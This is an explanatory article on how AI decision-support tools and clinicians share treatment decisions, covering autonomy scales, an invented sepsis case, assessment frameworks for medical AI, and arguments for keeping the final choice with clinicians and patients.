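# How AI and clinicians share treatment decisions, and what staff must understand about the AI

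## How AI enters a treatment decision

AI decision support is software that uses a learned model to inform or recommend a clinical decision that a person then makes. A treatment decision concerns a drug, a dose, a procedure or a longer plan of care. An output that names one of these for a particular patient is a treatment recommendation. Hospitals that adopt such software have to settle who makes the final decision, what staff must know about the system, and how to check its advice against accepted practice.

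Computers have advised on treatment since the 1980s. The expert systems of that period applied "if-then" rules taken from human specialists, according to *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025). Since the start of this century, developers have increasingly trained models on data instead, and the newest tools generate text. In the most common arrangement today, the software recommends a course of action based on the electronic record, and the clinician talks with the patient and then decides whether to follow the recommendation. Lawton and colleagues tested this arrangement alongside five alternatives.

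### The steps of a treatment decision

Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher of medicine, held that clinical judgement means answering three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for the patient. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) observe that AI now helps with "what can be done" by outlining the alternatives, and they leave "what should be done" to the clinician. Dividing these questions further makes it easier to see where software enters.

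| Step | What the clinician does | What an AI system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the patient | Examines, orders tests, reads the record | Inform: summarise notes, flag abnormal values, compute a risk |
| List the options | Names the treatments open to this patient | Inform: retrieve guideline passages, draft a list |
| Estimate benefit and harm | Judges the likely result of each option | Inform: predict an outcome for each option |
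| Weigh preferences | Asks what matters to the patient | Inform: put the options into plain language |
| Choose | Settles on a drug, dose or procedure | Recommend: name one treatment |
| Act | Prescribes, infuses, operates | Act: change the setting of a pump or ventilator |
| Follow up | Checks the response and revises the plan | Inform, recommend or act: track the response, then propose or make the next change |

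Software can help with most of these steps without suggesting a treatment. The patient's preferences are the hardest for it to account for, because hospital records contain many blood pressures and drug doses but very little about, for example, whether someone would accept dialysis for a better chance of survival. Developers can also decide in advance how to weigh the outcomes, without clinicians or patients noticing. If they build a system to rank treatments by deaths in hospital, they have already decided that survival to discharge counts and that kidney damage or a slow recovery does not.

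### Risk scores, treatment recommenders and language models

A risk score estimates the probability of an event from a set of measurements. Developers fit a formula to data from past patients whose outcomes they know, so that each input, such as age or blood pressure, raises or lowers the estimate. Examples include QRISK, which British doctors use for heart attack and stroke, and FRAX, for fractures. The score informs the decision, but a person or a guideline still has to set the level of risk at which a drug is worth taking.

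A treatment recommender that learns from patient records compares the treatment options themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The system summarises a patient's record in four-hour blocks and finds the 100 most similar blocks among past patients. It groups these blocks by the treatment doctors gave, calculates the share of patients in each group who died in hospital, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

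Other recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which the software learns a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state a patient may be in. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total of future rewards, which the developers define. The best-known medical case is the "AI Clinician", a 2018 system for sepsis. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), three of whom helped develop it, explain in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* why such a system is harder to test than one that labels images. A model that labels skin tumours can be tested against right answers, whereas a sepsis policy is supposed to improve on the doctors whose decisions it learned from, and nobody can let it experiment freely on patients. Treatment may also affect blood pressure at once, the kidneys hours or days later, and survival weeks afterwards, so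 developers have to choose which of these effects to reward.

A language model that drafts treatment plans is trained on very large collections of text to predict which words are likely to come next. When a clinician supplies a patient's notes and a question, the model uses these predictions to generate a plan piece by piece. It can do this without estimating the outcome of any option, so a fluent plan may not be based on any death rate or trial result. Developers can add a search step that retrieves guidelines or studies and adds them to the text the model works from. They can also build an agent around the model. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes agents that break a task into parts, call specialised tools and present the combined result for a clinician to review before anyone acts on it.

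### Autonomy levels

The same model can show advice on a screen that a doctor is free to ignore, or control a pump that changes a dose. These uses differ in their autonomy level, which is how much of a decision the AI takes without a person approving it first. Medical scales of autonomy are mostly based on those for self-driving cars. Festor and colleagues give one such scale, with a drug-dosing example at every level.

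| Level | The AI's part | Drug-dosing example | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Standard care | Human |
| 1 | Suggests | Clinicians can see a recommended dose and may disregard it | Human |
| 2 | Decides under permanent human oversight | The AI changes doses while a doctor continually checks | Human |
| 3 | Decides without continuous oversight, with a human as backup | The AI changes doses and calls for help when it is uncertain | AI |
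| 4 | Decides with no human backup | The AI changes doses alone | AI |

The major step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A pump that adjusts a sedative while an anaesthetist watches is at Level 2, because the anaesthetist can take over at any moment. At Level 3 nobody watches continuously, so safety depends on whether the system can detect the situations it handles badly. Festor and colleagues give the example of ventilators that adapt their support to the patient during weaning, the gradual return to unassisted breathing. In 2021 they judged Level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing and doubted it would ever be desirable. They also insist that a level means little apart from the task and setting, since the same degree of independence carries very different risks in different places.

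The word "autonomous" has a second meaning in American medicine. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which the association's editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into classes for the codes with which US doctors bill for their work. Assistive software presents relevant data without a score or a conclusion. Augmentative software derives a score, index or category, which might feed into the planning of an operation. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion with no doctor involved along the way, and this class has three levels:

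- At Level I the software recommends a specific treatment or diagnosis, and a doctor must use judgement to implement or reject it.
- At Level II an action is pending, and the doctor has a reasonable opportunity to cancel it before it takes effect.
- At Level III the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

A dose recommendation that a doctor must accept or reject is therefore "autonomous" for billing purposes, although Festor's scale would put it at Level 1, the lowest level that involves AI. This label could easily mislead a buyer. For example, the entry for one billing code, AAPC's *CPT® 0740T, Under Remote Insulin Dose Calculation and Monitoring System*, covers setting up an "autonomous" system that recommends insulin doses. A buyer can't tell from that word alone whether anyone approves a dose before the patient takes it, and that approval matters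 more than the label in determining who decides.

In practice the newest systems have been given little independence. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of AI agents in healthcare,

 found "tightly bounded assistance", with interpretation and intervention left to people. One participant in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* said that the European Union had approved only one system built on a language model as a medical device, a question-answering tool that works under direct clinician oversight. That is a single interviewee's account. Still, it sits in an interesting contrast with the ventilators: a narrow device with one task already works at Level 3, while software that can discuss almost any treatment mostly stays at Level 1.

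### An invented patient with sepsis

A 60-year-old woman is in intensive care with pneumonia, sepsis and a history of heart failure. She weighs 70 kg and has received 2.1 litres of intravenous fluid. Her mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, is still only 58 mm Hg, and blood tests suggest that her tissues are short of oxygen. Her doctor has to decide how much more fluid to give over the next four hours and whether to start a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Her organs may not get enough blood if she is undertreated, but too much fluid may overload her weak heart.

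The doctor can first consult a clinical guideline, which is a set of evidence-based treatment recommendations from a professional or public body. The main one for sepsis is the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), written by a 69-person panel. According to NEJM Clinician's overview, the panel considered cost, equity, feasibility and patient values as well as the evidence. It suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which this patient has had, and then a vasopressor if low blood pressure persists. It recommends an initial pressure target of 65 mm Hg. Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor, but the panel accepts either norepinephrine or epinephrine for patients whose heart is also impaired. The panel leaves open whether to give further fluid liberally or restrictively, depending on the patient, with heart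 failure among the factors to consider.

Now suppose that the hospital has a recommender built on the nearest-neighbour pattern of the sepsis system above, with no minimum size for the groups it compares. It finds 100 similar cases, with these invented results:

| Treatment over the next four hours | Similar cases | Deaths in hospital | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 litre of fluid, no vasopressor | 37 | 13 | 35% |
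| No fluid, one vasopressor | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Up to 1 litre of fluid, one vasopressor | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| More than 1 litre of fluid, one vasopressor | 8 | 2 | 25% |

The system recommends more than a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, because 25% is the lowest rate.

**Model logic** is how the system gets from a patient's data to its output, in general or in one case. Here, a doctor who knows the general logic knows that the percentages are death rates among past patients who received each treatment, not measured effects of the treatment. The eight patients who received the most fluid may have done well because their doctors gave that much only to people with strong hearts. A doctor who knows the logic of this case also knows that the advice rests on those eight patients, and that one more death among them would have raised the rate to 37.5% and turned the best option into the worst.

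Sivaraman and colleagues' system uses a neural network to judge which patients are similar. The network learned by restoring patient records that the developers had deliberately corrupted. A doctor can inspect the similar patients it finds, but may not be able to tell why they count as similar or whether they resemble the current patient in the ways that matter for decisions about fluid.

An **explanation** is information shown with an output that is meant to show why the system produced it. The table above could serve as one, as could a list of the measurements that most influenced the result or a paragraph of reasons from a language model. An explanation may convey the model's logic well or badly. A screen that showed only "25% predicted mortality, lowest of four options" would be accurate but would leave out the eight patients.

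**Model limits** are the patients, settings and inputs for which the system is untested or known to fail. Some follow from the system's design. The real sepsis model offers four choices about fluid balance and three about vasopressors, so it cannot propose a small amount of fluid followed by a vasopressor only if the fluid fails. It also doesn't specify which vasopressor to use. The model uses only structured data, so for their experiment on whether doctors overcome poor advice, the researchers had to add findings from physical examinations and scans to the case descriptions. In the invented case, an ultrasound scan of the patient's heart could be the most important finding and still have no influence on the recommendation.

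Other limits appear only in testing. Sivaraman and colleagues estimated how their model's choices would have performed in 6,928 patients not used to train it, using a score that combines survival with changes in organ failure. Overall, the model's choices scored an estimated 2.97 points better than the treating doctors' choices, but among patients with abnormal values across many organ systems they scored an estimated 2.98 points worse. The second estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference from the doctors, but the drop in performance compared with other patients was statistically significant. Severe illness alone produced no such drop. A useful statement of this model's limits would therefore warn about complicated patients, who may well include the woman with heart failure, rather than about very sick patients in general.

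A doctor who has never heard of nearest neighbours can still learn that the system does worse in complicated cases and treat its advice with more caution there. But no doctor could work out how the model performed in those 6,928 patients from the calculation alone, even with a perfect understanding of it.

Both kinds of knowledge are meant to help staff avoid two errors. **Over-reliance**, also called automation bias, means following AI advice that is wrong. For example, the doctor might give the extra litre because the system recommended it, even though the fluid would overload the patient's heart. **Under-reliance** means rejecting AI advice that is right, such as dismissing the recommendation to start a vasopressor while the patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low.

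Counting either error requires a standard for what was right. The guideline provides one for the vasopressor, although its panel rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. It doesn't provide one for the extra litre in this patient's case. Her outcome may not show whether the decision was right either, because she will go through many more treatment decisions before she leaves intensive care, and those could affect whether she recovers or dies as much as this one.

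## What assessment frameworks ask about roles, training and guidelines

A hospital deciding how to use a sepsis recommender could consult an assessment framework, a structured list of questions for judging whether to adopt a health technology. Dozens of these now cover medical AI. They serve different readers at different times, which explains much of what they include and leave out.

### Who uses the frameworks, and when

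Health technology assessment (HTA) formally evaluates a technology's effects, costs and consequences to help policymakers decide whether a health system will use or pay for it. In Europe, assessors mainly refer to the Core Model of EUnetHTA, a network of HTA agencies, and have mostly applied it to drugs and medical devices. Its nine domains range from the health problem and clinical effectiveness to ethics, organisation and law. Jacob (2025), in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, estimates that a conventional assessment takes about a year, a long time for software with a shorter product life than most medical devices.

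Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include in a published study so that readers can judge the work and repeat it. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, introduced DECIDE-AI, which covers the first small-scale use of an AI system with real patients. They compare this stage with the early phases of drug testing. Other guidelines cover the work before and after it: TRIPOD-AI for building a prediction model, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol of a randomised trial and CONSORT-AI for the trial's results. Researchers who follow these guidelines explain how their study worked, but they don't have to show that the right person made the decisions or that the training was good enough.

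Hospitals can use adoption checklists, such as the *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American body. Developers and hospital teams complete it during planning, before a pilot, before full deployment, and at intervals afterwards. A "reporter" collects evidence for each criterion, and a "reviewer", who may be an executive or an outsider, judges whether the evidence meets it. A hospital can also demand this evidence from a vendor before buying. None of these frameworks is a law, and legal duties on oversight and training apply separately.

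People also use reporting guidelines for purposes they don't suit. In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026) warn that developers may treat the guidelines as instructions for doing research, and that readers may treat them as measures of a study's quality. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* uses DECIDE-AI as a measure of quality, grading six studies by how many of the guideline's AI items they report. A high score can mislead a hospital, because a study that reports ten minutes of training has met the reporting requirement, however little the doctors learned. Vasey and colleagues wrote the guideline for live care, but researchers also use it in other settings. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose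 Monitoring in Diabetes*, for example, follows it in reporting an evaluation on 12 simulated cases.

### What 44 papers on evaluation cover

Jacob reviewed 44 papers, published between January 2019 and July 2024, on how to evaluate AI tools for clinicians. Jacob sorted the papers' criteria into 28 headings, counted how many papers mention each one, and turned the headings into questions for an assessor. The result is the AI for IMPACTS framework.

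Fairness came up most often, in 32 of the 44 papers. Transparency appeared in 27, explainability and interpretability in 19, and training and support in 17. Only 14 covered "human in command", Jacob's term for clinicians' control over the AI. These figures count mentions, so a paper with one sentence on training counts as much as one with a full syllabus. Twelve of the papers focus on medical imaging, where the AI usually produces a finding on a scan and treatment comes later.

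An assessor has to judge whether the tool allows clinicians to "maintain control and override AI-generated decisions, when necessary". This is the plainest statement of who decides in any of the frameworks discussed here, but it treats control as a property of the tool. A recommender with a "reject" button would pass, even in a hospital where a junior doctor would not dare to press it.

The question on training is whether users have the resources, guidance and help they need to operate the tool. Jacob adds that programmes should teach staff to use the interface, interpret the outputs and understand the tool's limitations, and should make them aware of what can affect its performance. Most of this is about the model's limits. Model logic is covered under the tool's performance, where the assessor judges whether the tool can show how it reached a decision in a way clinicians can understand.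 Neither question requires anyone to test what staff know after training.

AI for IMPACTS has no separate criterion for guideline concordance, the share of cases in which a decision matches what the applicable guideline recommends. The closest question is under safety, where the assessor judges whether the tool reliably adheres to "clinical standards". A question on maintenance covers whether updates keep the tool in line with evolving medical practice. Either question could lead an assessor to compare the AI's advice with a guideline. But Jacob's discussion of safety is about regulations, monitoring and avoiding harm, and another assessor could reasonably answer both questions without consulting a guideline.

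### How experts rated the topics

Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024), in *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*, used a Delphi survey to find out what an HTA of medical AI should include. In a Delphi survey, experts rate items in rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing how the group voted. The 46 experts, nearly all based in Europe, rated 65 topics from 1 to 9. Forty-five topics came from the Core Model and 20 from a search of the AI literature. A topic counted as critical if at least 70% of the experts who rated it gave it 7 or more. Forty-eight topics met this threshold, led by the accuracy of the model and patient safety.

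Di Bidino and colleagues also ranked whole domains, and organisational aspects came last. Only one of the five organisational topics, process-related costs, reached the threshold. The researchers say this result needs further investigation because they expect AI to disrupt how health services are organised.

The votes on individual topics are more useful for treatment decisions than the ranking of domains. The survey's *Supplementary Material 3* lists these votes, and *Supplementary Material 2* gives the short descriptions that went with the topics.

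| Topic | What the description covers | Votes for "critical" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of limitations | Limits on use, such as particular patient groups or equipment | 37 of 42 | 88% |
| Human agency and oversight | A human in the loop, feedback, management by humans | 39 of 45 | 87% |
| Training and information needed | Requirements and qualifications for using the technology | 39 of 46 | 85% |
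| Current management of the condition | Current treatment or diagnosis, guidelines, alternatives | 38 of 45 | 84% |
| Explainability | Explaining the AI's process and reasoning in human terms | 34 of 44 | 77% |
| Interpretability | How far anyone can observe cause and effect within the system | 31 of 44 | 70% |
| Health delivery process | Work processes, patient flow, staff training, quality monitoring | 31 of 46 | 67% |
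| Change-in-management | Improved detection, changed management decisions, hospital stays | 30 of 45 | 67% |
| Patient centredness | Shared decision-making, individual preferences | 28 of 43 | 65% |

The experts considered it critical to examine what qualifications users need, but the topic that includes "proper training of staff" fell two votes short of being rated critical. An assessor who kept only the critical topics would record what a doctor must know to use the sepsis recommender, but might never ask how the hospital plans to teach it. The vote doesn't show how the experts rated staff training on its own, because the same topic also covers patient flow and several other matters.

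"Change-in-management", a topic in the clinical effectiveness domain, concerns whether the technology changes decisions about how to manage a patient's condition, not organisational change. It also missed the threshold by two votes. Its exclusion is strange for AI that recommends treatments, because a system that never changes what doctors do can hardly improve what happens to their patients.

The survey has no separate topic for guidelines, which come under the current management of the condition, together with existing treatments and alternatives. An assessor would therefore describe the sepsis guideline as background to the technology, but would not have to count how often the AI's advice agrees with it.

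The experts rated disclosure of limitations above explainability and interpretability. This fits the sepsis model, whose weakness with complicated patients appeared only in testing. But the difference may partly reflect confusion over the last two terms, which Di Bidino and colleagues acknowledge have no agreed definitions. The panel included only 12 clinicians and four patients or patient advocates. The survey's questions covered AI in general, but it was part of a project on predicting dementia. A panel chosen for its experience of treatment decisions might have voted differently on topics that passed or failed by two or three votes.

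### DECIDE-AI, MAS-AI, NICE and CHAI

DECIDE-AI has 27 items, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to choose. Vasey and colleagues restrict it to systems that support human intelligence rather than replace it, so they assume some sharing of the decision. According to Evans and colleagues, researchers who follow DECIDE-AI report in detail how the AI contributed to decisions. They describe the users and the training those users received, and they report how far professionals agreed with the system and whether its output changed their minds.

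If researchers tested the sepsis recommender in this way, their paper would report how often doctors accepted its advice, and how often a doctor who had planned to wait started a vasopressor after seeing that advice. It would also report the doctors' learning curves, meaning how their use of the system changed with experience. If half the doctors misread the screen in the first two weeks, a six-month average might not show it.

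Agreement figures can't measure over-reliance without a standard for judging the AI's advice. The DECIDE-AI checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, provides part of that standard by requiring authors to describe "the current standard practice" for the condition. A sepsis paper could meet this requirement by summarising the guideline, which would show readers what care patients would otherwise have received, but not how often the AI's advice differed from that care.

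The experts behind DECIDE-AI also chose not to include a recommendation on whether users can interpret the output. *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* gives their reason, which is that a system's clinical value may not depend on its interpretability. They left out users' trust as well, because researchers have no accepted way to measure it. HTA agencies have taken a different view of interpretability. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* (2023) concludes from their requirements that it is crucial for diagnosis, prevention and treatment. So a system could perform well in a study that meets every DECIDE-AI item, and an HTA agency could still raise questions the study didn't address.

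MAS-AI is a health technology assessment model for AI in medical imaging, which is closer to diagnosis than to treatment. Its Danish developers based it on literature reviews and expert advice. Jacob codes it as covering training, human in command, explainability and transparency. Only a minority of sources in the review cover both training and human control. The codes record only whether a source covers a subject, not what training a hospital should provide or who should decide.

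The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, which companies can use to prepare for an assessment in the UK. Evans and colleagues describe the 2022 edition, under which companies should state what expertise or training users need and have suitable plans for communication. Companies should also show that relevant professionals helped to design, develop or test the technology, or at least support its deployment. NICE wants evidence that experts in the field consider the technology useful, and it recommends that professionals validate how the technology represents clinical processes. This validation could include comparing a treatment recommender with a guideline. Most of these requirements concern professionals' role in creating and endorsing a technology rather than their authority over a particular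 patient's treatment.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) wrote its criteria as yes-or-no questions, although reviewers can also answer "partial", and it set no passing score. One criterion at the checkpoint before a pilot requires the team to show that it has assigned roles and responsibilities and has a way to assess "the level of system understanding among users and stakeholders". This goes further than AI for IMPACTS, because the team has to find out what people understand as well as supply training materials. CHAI does not say how much understanding is enough, and it states that this version of the checklist does not prescribe roles and responsibilities. None of the first 40 criteria at this checkpoint mentions clinical guidelines.

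CHAI also has a licensed clinician classify the risk of each system, using a scale from an international group of device regulators. The class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output influences care. In a critical condition such as sepsis, software that informs care is in Class II, software that drives it is in Class III, and software that treats or diagnoses is in Class IV. The same model could therefore move up two classes if its use changed from informing care to treating or diagnosing. A hospital could use the class to judge how dangerous a mistake might be, but would still have to decide who approves a dose.

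### The answers side by side

| Framework | Main users | Sharing of decisions | Training | Clinical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for IMPACTS, from Jacob | Assessors of AI tools for clinicians | Clinicians keep control and can override the AI "when necessary" | Resources, guidance and help for users | No separate criterion; safety includes adherence to clinical standards |
| Core Model with added AI topics, from Di Bidino and colleagues | HTA bodies | A human in the loop; management by humans | User qualifications rated critical; the topic with staff training fell short | Part of the background on current care |
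| MAS-AI, as coded by Jacob | Assessors of imaging AI | Covers human in command | Covers training and support | No separate code |
| NICE evidence standards, as described by Evans and colleagues | Companies and assessors in the UK | Professionals take part in development or support deployment | Indicate the expertise or training users need | Professionals validate how the technology represents clinical processes |
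| DECIDE-AI, from Vasey and colleagues | Researchers reporting first use with patients | Report how the AI contributed to decisions and whether users agreed | Report the training given and users' learning curves | Describe current standard practice |
| CHAI checklist, from Coalition for Health AI | Developers and hospital teams | Assign roles, without prescribing them | Have a way to assess users' understanding | No mention in the first 40 pre-pilot criteria |

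All six frameworks treat human involvement and training as relevant in some form, but none specifies how much training is enough. The guidelines column is the weakest. Its entries refer to standards, current practice or clinical processes, but none requires anyone to count how often the AI's advice matches a guideline.

This may be because most of the frameworks cover diagnosis and treatment together. Accuracy, the topic the Delphi panel rated highest, is a better measure for a diagnostic tool than for a treatment recommender. Assessors of a treatment recommender have a greater need for an outside standard, such as a guideline. Frameworks written with scans in mind would not reveal this need.

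### Professionals as users and as experts

Evans and colleagues examined how health professionals feature in 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating, reporting or appraising decision support. Nine made no recommendations about professionals. The other 23 mostly treated them as end users who need a clear screen and some training, and whose behaviour researchers might study. A minority also treated them as experts who could improve the system, but none of the reporting guidelines did.

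The difference matters because a doctor who first encounters a system at the bedside can only accept or reject what it offers. A user of the sepsis model, for example, discovers the gaps in its fixed menu of treatments while treating a patient. An intensive care specialist on the design team could have pointed out those gaps while the developers could still change the menu, and could also have questioned which outcomes the system should count.

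Evans and colleagues found a few frameworks that recommend experts help choose the clinical problem, suggest which variables to include, and check predictions for errors before a live test. Two of the frameworks also note that panels of clinicians have probably set the "ground truth" against which developers test a model. Accepted practice may therefore enter an evaluation through the opinions of a few specialists, who may or may not follow the guideline. A hospital that reads that a model is 90% accurate would benefit from finding out who set the ground truth.

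No framework in the review recommended involving professionals in preparing the data or in monitoring a system after deployment. Evans and colleagues regard both as missed opportunities. Clinicians know how their hospital records diagnoses and treatments, and these recording practices can distort what a model learns. Clinicians are also often the first to see odd advice from a system. However, the researchers caution against overloading busy clinicians with another reporting duty.

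Earlier frameworks also had little on monitoring. Crossnohere, Elsaid and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, examined 14 of them and found that surveillance after deployment received the least attention of any stage, and that only half covered engagement with the people the AI would affect. Evans and colleagues still found recommendations on surveillance in only three of 32 frameworks. The CHAI checklist, which is not among the 32, is an exception because its last checkpoint recurs for as long as the system is in use.

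Frameworks also give little guidance on how to tell staff about a model. Evans and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends giving users information on a system's intended use, performance, data and limitations. The agency does not say how to present it. A hospital could comply with a forty-page technical file or with one line on the screen, such as a warning that the sepsis model performs worse in complicated patients. The one-line warning would probably help the woman with heart failure more than the file would, but the agency gives no reason to prefer it.

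### When people and the AI disagree

In the case of the woman with sepsis, the system recommends more than a litre of fluid. The junior doctor on duty wants to follow the recommendation, but the consultant, on the telephone, thinks the fluid will overload the patient's heart. None of these frameworks settles which doctor should decide. Under AI for IMPACTS, clinicians can override the AI, but here the clinicians disagree with each other. CHAI would have the hospital assign roles in advance and let it decide what those roles involve. The Delphi survey describes oversight as "management by humans", which fits either doctor. Researchers following DECIDE-AI would record the disagreement and report it afterwards.

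Some of this vagueness is reasonable. The frameworks have to cover technologies as different as risk scores and self-adjusting pumps, and the experts in the Delphi study wanted a framework flexible enough to do so. Hospitals also already have a chain of command. A consultant outranks a junior doctor whether the junior's idea came from a textbook or a computer, and a national framework doesn't need to repeat this.

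Other gaps are harder to defend because the chain of command doesn't fill them. The phrase "when necessary" leaves open whether a doctor must give a reason for rejecting the AI's advice. If only rejections need a written reason, accepting the advice is easier for a tired doctor, so the rule may encourage over-reliance. If neither choice needs a reason, the hospital lacks the record it needs to find out whether its doctors reject good advice or accept bad advice. The frameworks also don't settle what should happen when the AI departs from the guideline and the doctor agrees with the AI. A hospital could treat this as an ordinary clinical judgement or require a second opinion.

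*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends that evaluations of radiotherapy models document how clinicians review, override or act on the models' recommendations, without waiting for researchers to establish the models' accuracy. The advice would suit other treatments equally well. A hospital that logged clinicians' responses during a pilot could use those cases to write its rules for when clinicians and the AI disagree.

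These arrangements largely leave out the patient. The topic that covers shared decision-making and individual preferences received 65% of the Delphi votes, which was below the threshold. The experts did rate other topics on patients' autonomy and perspectives as critical. Even so, an HTA built only from the critical topics could examine in detail whether doctors can overrule the AI, but not whether the patient had any part in choosing between more fluid and a vasopressor.

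### How few frameworks have evidence behind them

Most frameworks rest on their authors' judgement or on agreement among experts. Crossnohere and colleagues described the 14 frameworks in their 2022 review as generally based on consensus rather than evidence. Later reviews show little sign of change. Of the 44 papers in Jacob's review, 28 contained no validation of their findings and another eight only partial validation, such as expert consensus. Twenty-one had no dedicated methods section, so readers could not properly check how their authors arrived at the criteria. Evans and colleagues found that none of the government publications they reviewed explains how its recommendations were developed.

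DECIDE-AI is among the better documented frameworks. It reports two rounds of voting and a consensus meeting, after which 16 further experts were asked whether each AI item was clear and practical. This is good evidence that the checklist is usable. CHAI acknowledges that its own checklist is at an early stage. It wants organisations to stress-test this version and does not expect every recommended practice to be feasible yet.

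AI for IMPACTS has not yet been validated. Jacob plans a Delphi survey, which would show whether experts agree on the criteria and which ones they consider most important, but not whether hospitals that use the framework choose better systems, train their staff better or catch more wrong recommendations. Neither Jacob nor Evans and colleagues report a study comparing hospitals that use a framework with hospitals that don't.

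The number of frameworks keeps growing. Thirteen of the papers in Jacob's review each produced a named framework, and Jacob reports that people often struggle to choose between them. *Ethical, Legal, and Social Assessment of AI-Based Technologies for Prevention and Diagnosis* describes a dispute over whether new frameworks meet a real need or merely repeat old analysis, and proposes 13 more issues to add to the Core Model. For treatment decisions, the case for another general list looks weak, because most existing lists already include human control and training. A trial of one existing checklist in a few hospitals, with a written rule for disagreements and a count of departures from the guideline, would produce evidence that these reviews could not find.

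## The case for the clinician deciding with AI advice

The frameworks leave the hospital to work out who decides when the junior doctor and the consultant disagree about the extra litre of fluid. Many doctors and ethicists would at least settle in advance that a clinician should make the decision and treat the AI's output as one piece of advice among others.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defended this view in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing written cases, and want doctors to welcome its growing accuracy. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they say this choice has no single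 "correct" answer. More accurate AI would therefore not refute their argument.

Professional bodies take similar positions. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians' Board of Regents approved a position paper on AI. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the college wants autonomous AI used rarely, only for simple, low-risk decisions, and always with a clinician able to step in. The American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society hold doctors ultimately responsible for decisions that fit patients' goals and circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

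### Probabilities and values

One argument for this view is that a model can estimate how likely each result of a treatment is, but how much each result matters depends on the patient. Treatments differ in, for example, the chance of a cure, the side effects and the recovery time, so two people with the same scan and the same probabilities may have good reason to choose different treatments.

An invented example shows why accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an operation for back pain gives an 80% chance of lasting relief and physiotherapy gives a 70% chance. Relief is worth 100 points to every patient, but each patient who has the operation loses *c* points to pain, risk and weeks of recovery, and *c* varies from patient to patient. The operation scores 80 − *c* and physiotherapy scores 70, so the operation is better only for patients whose *c* is below 10. Someone desperate to return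 to physical work might put *c* at 5, while someone who dreads surgery might put it at 20. A model that estimates both percentages perfectly could still give one of these patients the wrong advice.

Decisions of this kind are common. The Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), an opinion article by physicians, lists low-risk prostate cancer, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and chronic knee or back pain, where the medical differences between the options are often small or uncertain. The physicians estimate that roughly a quarter of US healthcare spending involves decisions in which patients' preferences meaningfully affect the outcome. The argument is weaker when nearly all patients would want the same thing, such as treatment for dangerously low blood pressure.

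Developers make the problem worse if they fix one value of *c* for everyone, because the software then ranks the two treatments in the same order for both patients. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised this concern about systems that recommend treatments, with IBM's Watson for Oncology as her example. She warned that fixed and hidden values could bring back paternalism, with a computer rather than a doctor choosing for the patient.

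McDougall called for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals and helps clinicians to discuss them. In the back pain example, the software could ask the patient for *c*. Her argument therefore counts against systems with fixed values more than against AI in general.

Defenders of the clinician's role can reply that patients often don't have a value of *c* ready to give. In the Los Angeles Times article, a friend asked one of the physicians what to do after reading in an AI tool's answer that surgery might be necessary. When asked what mattered most, the friend fell silent. The article also describes a retired teacher who arrived frightened because a symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. Conversation revealed that the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, which medication and monitoring made easier.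 Advocates chose these stories, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

Software can also predict a patient's preferences without asking about them. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 67 studies on AI and patients' values. Many of the tools predicted what patients would prefer, but few helped patients think about their own priorities. Di Palma and colleagues would let AI suggest possible priorities or prompt questions, but not replace the patient's own account when the patient can take part. The woman with sepsis may be too ill to say what she wants, in which case this limit would not apply.

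### What the record leaves out

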